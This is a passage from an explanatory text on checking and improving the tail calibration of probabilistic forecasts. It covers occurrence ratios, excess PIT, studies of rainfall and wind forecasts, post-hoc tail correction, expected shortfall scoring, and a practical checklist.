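Allen and colleagues extend this kind of counting into a test they call tail calibration. One part checks how often outcomes exceed a threshold $t$, and the other checks how far they exceed it.

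The **occurrence ratio** divides $n_t$, the number of outcomes above $t$, by the number the forecasts predicted:

$$\frac{n_t}{\sum_{i=1}^n \left[1-F_i(t)\right]}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts gave too little probability to exceeding the threshold. (The studies of record-breaking weather put the forecasts on top, so their ratios read the other way round.)

The **severity check** uses only the cases in which the outcome exceeded $t$. For each one, the evaluator calculates the excess PIT, which is the outcome's position within the part of the forecast distribution above $t$:

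$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}$$

If a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 15 mm and a 4% chance of more than 20 mm, and 20 mm falls, the excess PIT is $(0.96-0.90)/0.10 = 0.6$. Excess PIT values, like ordinary PIT values, should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 indicate that the forecast tail is too light, and too many near 0 that it is too heavy.

Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who multiplies every probability above the threshold by ten leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so they pass the severity check despite an occurrence ratio of 0.1. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed forecaster" who passes the occurrence check but fails the severity check. In their example, the outcome follows an exponential distribution whose rate varies randomly from day to day. The forecaster knows how the rate varies in general, but each day issues an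 exponential distribution with a random rate unrelated to the true one.

If the rates have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/4, about 1.2% of outcomes are above 8. The forecast probability also averages 1.2%, so the occurrence ratio is 1, as it is at every threshold. But very large outcomes mostly happen on days when the true distribution is unusually wide, and the forecaster doesn't know which days those are. Outcomes above 8 exceed the threshold by 4 on average, while the forecasts for those days imply an average excess of 1.33. As the threshold rises, the excess PIT values concentrate closer to 1.

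To combine the two checks in one plot, the evaluator chooses a value $u$ between 0 and 1, counts the exceedances with an excess PIT of at most $u$, and divides by the predicted number of exceedances:

$$\hat R_t(u) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i>t}\mathbb{1}\{z_i\le u\}}{\sum_{i=1}^n(1-F_i(t))}$$

For a tail-calibrated forecast, the plot of $\hat R_t(u)$ against $u$ follows the diagonal. Its height at $u = 1$ is the occurrence ratio, so a curve that ends well above or below 1 indicates that the forecast predicted the wrong number of events. A curve that sags in the middle but ends at 1 indicates that events were more severe than forecast. Allen and colleagues define tail calibration in the limit as the threshold approaches the largest possible outcome, so in practice the evaluator draws the curve for several rising thresholds and checks whether it stays near the diagonal.

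An ordinary PIT histogram can't replace this test, because it can be flat even when the tail probabilities are far off. In a simpler version of the unfocused forecaster example, outcomes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The histogram is again flat, but the two forecasts give probabilities of 5% and 55% to an outcome above 0.9, an average of 30%, when the true probability is 10%.

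Opposite errors can cancel in the tail checks too. A forecaster who gives 1.5 times the true tail probability on half the days and 0.5 times on the rest can pass both checks. Splitting the cases into groups can reveal these errors, but each group then contains fewer extreme events.

### Rain forecasts that fail only in the tail

Allen and colleagues tested 81,548 one-day ECMWF rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past rainfall, so about 400 of the observations would be above 15 mm.

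They compared the 51 raw members with three continuous distributions. The first was a logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has somewhat heavier tails, with its mean and spread taken from the members. The other two were post-processed forecasts that corrected the mean and spread using 20 years of past forecasts. One used a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, a family designed for extremes that allows a heavier tail.

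The raw ensemble was too narrow overall and became less reliable as the threshold rose. Smoothing it with the logistic curve improved the tail but seemed to make the overall calibration worse. Both post-processed forecasts looked much more reliable on the ordinary PIT check. In the tail, though, the logistic version was badly miscalibrated and gave too little probability to very heavy rain. The extreme value version stayed close to the diagonal. The logistic version scored about 1% better on the CRPS, so an evaluator who relied on that score would have chosen the wrong forecast for flood warnings.

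Statistical tests also rejected the severity of the extreme value forecasts at 5 and 10 mm, with p-values of 0.01 or less, and the occurrence test at 15 mm gave a p-value of 0.04. These tests treat every station and day as independent, but one storm can soak many stations, so the evidence against all four methods is weaker than the p-values indicate. The ranking of the methods is more convincing than any single rejection, because the other three had p-values of practically zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm.

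A supplementary analysis used a separate high threshold for each station. Forecasts of how often rain exceeded that threshold looked more reliable, but the post-processed tails were still too light. The analysis mentions three methods instead of four, so it's unclear whether the finding about light tails applies to the extreme value version.

### Training models to get the tail right

If a good CRPS doesn't ensure a reliable tail, a developer can change how the model is trained. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using output from the UK Met Office's ensemble to forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 weather stations. They defined extreme winds as those above 12.5 m/s, which made up about 2.5% of the training observations.

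The study tested three kinds of model: a linear correction of the ensemble's mean and spread, a neural network that makes the same kind of correction more flexibly, and a generative network that produces samples without assuming a shape for the distribution. None was calibrated in the tail when trained on the CRPS alone, so flexibility didn't solve the problem. The study also trained 100 copies of each network, differing only in the random elements of training, and found that their CRPS was almost the same but their tail calibration varied widely. A developer who trains one network and checks only its CRPS therefore can't tell whether its tail probabilities are reliable.

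The team then added a penalty to the CRPS during training. One version penalised tail miscalibration, measured as the average distance between the diagonal and a curve much like the one above. Another added the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the changes on new data relative to training on the CRPS alone, with the same penalty weight throughout. For the two kinds of network, each change compares averages over 100 copies.

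| Model | Added penalty | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% higher |
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% higher |
| Neural network | Tail miscalibration | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% higher |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% higher |
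| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% higher |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% higher |

The 187% increase in overall miscalibration looks worse than it is, because it was small to begin with in the linear model, and the tail improved by more in absolute terms. Even so, the threshold-weighted CRPS seems the better choice here, because it removed nearly half the tail miscalibration in every model and hardly changed the CRPS. Both penalties also made the tails of the 100 copies much more alike.

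The trade-off exists because the models can't represent the true distribution. If they could, the true distribution would have no tail miscalibration to penalise and would still have the lowest expected loss.

### Repairing the tail afterwards

Many forecasters can't retrain the model they use. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) describes a correction called PostTail that needs only the issued distributions and a set of past outcomes that the model wasn't trained on. The user chooses one threshold in advance, and the method learns two adjustments, one for the probability of exceeding the threshold and one for the distribution of the excess.

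Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, but after forecasts like that the event happened 15% of the time. PostTail raises the probability above the threshold to 15% and scales everything below it down from 90% to 85%, keeping its shape. If past excess PIT values were too often near 1, it also moves probability further out within the tail. With $P'$ for the corrected exceedance probability and $s$ for the adjustment learned from the excess PIT values, the new distribution above $t$ is

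$$F'(y) = 1 - P' + P'\,s\!\left(\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}\right)$$

Shahroudi and Kull tested PostTail on eight standard datasets, with the threshold at the 90th percentile. For models trained on the CRPS, the average distance from the diagonal fell from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points, and the CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS both improved slightly. For models trained with a tail penalty, the distance fell from 15.0 to 13.4 points, but both scores worsened. The smallest distance, 12.9 points, came from training with the threshold-weighted CRPS and then applying PostTail.

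These gains are modest, and the remaining error of about 13 points is still large. The 90th percentile also isn't very extreme. The CRPS-trained models with PostTail had better tail calibration than models trained on the tail penalty in 23 of 40 comparisons, which is little better than chance. In simulations with very few exceedances, the correction could make a good forecast worse unless the method shrank the correction towards no change. The smallest of the eight datasets has 308 rows, which leaves about 55 for learning the correction, with only five or six above the threshold.

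Assuming a shape for the correction reduces the number of extreme events needed to estimate it. In *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026) replace each forecast probability $\alpha$ with $1-(1-\alpha^a)^b$, where $a$ and $b$ vary with the conditions on the day. Ordinary outcomes help to estimate $a$ and $b$, whereas a method based on counting can use only events in the tail to estimate tail probabilities. In a simulation with 25 to 100 past cases, the assumed shape gave smaller errors than a flexible method, especially in the top 5% of the distribution.

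Cucuzzella and colleagues also prove that, as data accumulate, assuming a shape for the tail works for far rarer events than counting does, but only if that shape fits the true tail. If the shape is wrong, more data don't remove the error. The generalised Pareto formula has the same trade-off.

### Scoring the average of the worst outcomes

Banks and insurers often need to know how bad losses will be when they are bad. Expected shortfall is the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile. Writing $q_r$ for the $r$ quantile, the expected shortfall at level $p$ is

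$$\text{ES}_p = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 q_r\,dr$$

In the earlier repair-cost example, one repair in ten costs more than £36,000 (the 0.9 quantile), and those repairs cost £64,000 on average (the expected shortfall at that level).

Expected shortfall is less sensitive to extrapolation than the probability of a very distant event. In the rainfall example, where 20 mm is the 0.9 quantile, the three shapes give averages of 28.3, 30 and 32.5 mm for rainfall above that level, but very different probabilities of 100 mm.

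No score can reward an honest report of expected shortfall alone. Suppose expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. One investment always loses 10. Another loses 4 with probability 75% and 16 with probability 25%, so its worst half is split equally between losses of 4 and 16, which average 10. If a coin toss decides between the two investments, the worst half of the combined outcomes averages 11.5. But if a score rewarded honest reports, a report of 10 would have the best expected score for each investment, and therefore for the mixture too.

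The difficulty comes from the quantile, which is 10 for one investment and 4 for the other. Once the quantile is fixed, expected shortfall becomes an ordinary average, which can be scored. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, set out the family of scores for the two numbers together, which Fissler and Ziegel established in 2016. When the expected shortfall is positive, one simple member of the family for a reported quantile $v$, a reported expected shortfall $x$ and an outcome $y$ is

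$$S(v,x,y) = \ln x + \frac{1}{x}\left[v + \frac{\max(y-v,\,0)}{1-p}\right]$$

The expected value of the bracket is lowest when $v$ is the true $p$ quantile, where it equals the expected shortfall. The expected score is then $\ln x + \text{ES}_p/x$, which is lowest when $x = \text{ES}_p$. For the repair costs, reporting the correct quantile and expected shortfall, (36, 64), gives an expected score of 5.16. Reporting an expected shortfall of 45 with the correct quantile gives 5.23, and reporting a quantile of 20 with the correct expected shortfall gives 5.31.

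The score is sound in theory, but it needs data from the tail. A year of about 250 trading days contains only two or three losses beyond the 0.99 quantile, far too few to tell two good risk models apart.

### A checklist for tail probabilities

1. Fix the thresholds, the score and any grouping of cases before looking at the outcomes. An evaluator who sets the threshold just below last year's worst flood guarantees at least one exceedance, and so makes honest forecasts look too low. Thresholds should match decisions where possible, with one or two lower ones that have more data.

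2. Count independent events as well as exceedances. If 400 station readings above 15 mm came from 40 storms, the evidence is closer to 40 cases than to 400. A simple approach is to treat exceedances on neighbouring days and at nearby stations as one event.

3. Give an uncertainty interval for every occurrence ratio and every point on the diagnostic plot. With ten independent events and a ratio of 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8. With 100 events it runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. Allen and colleagues give formulas for independent cases. For weather that persists or spreads, a block bootstrap is safer.

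4. Treat an absence of events as weak evidence. If nothing exceeded the threshold in 300 independent cases, a true probability of up to 1% is still compatible with the data.

5. Pool places to get more events, but check that the pooled cases are comparable. A fixed threshold of 15 mm may be routine on a mountain and exceptional on a plain, so most of the events will come from the mountain. A high local quantile makes events equally rare everywhere, although it may not correspond to equal damage.

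6. State where the data end. If the highest threshold with a usable number of events is 50 mm, a probability for 100 mm depends on the assumed tail shape. The forecast should give that assumption and show how the probability changes under other plausible shapes.
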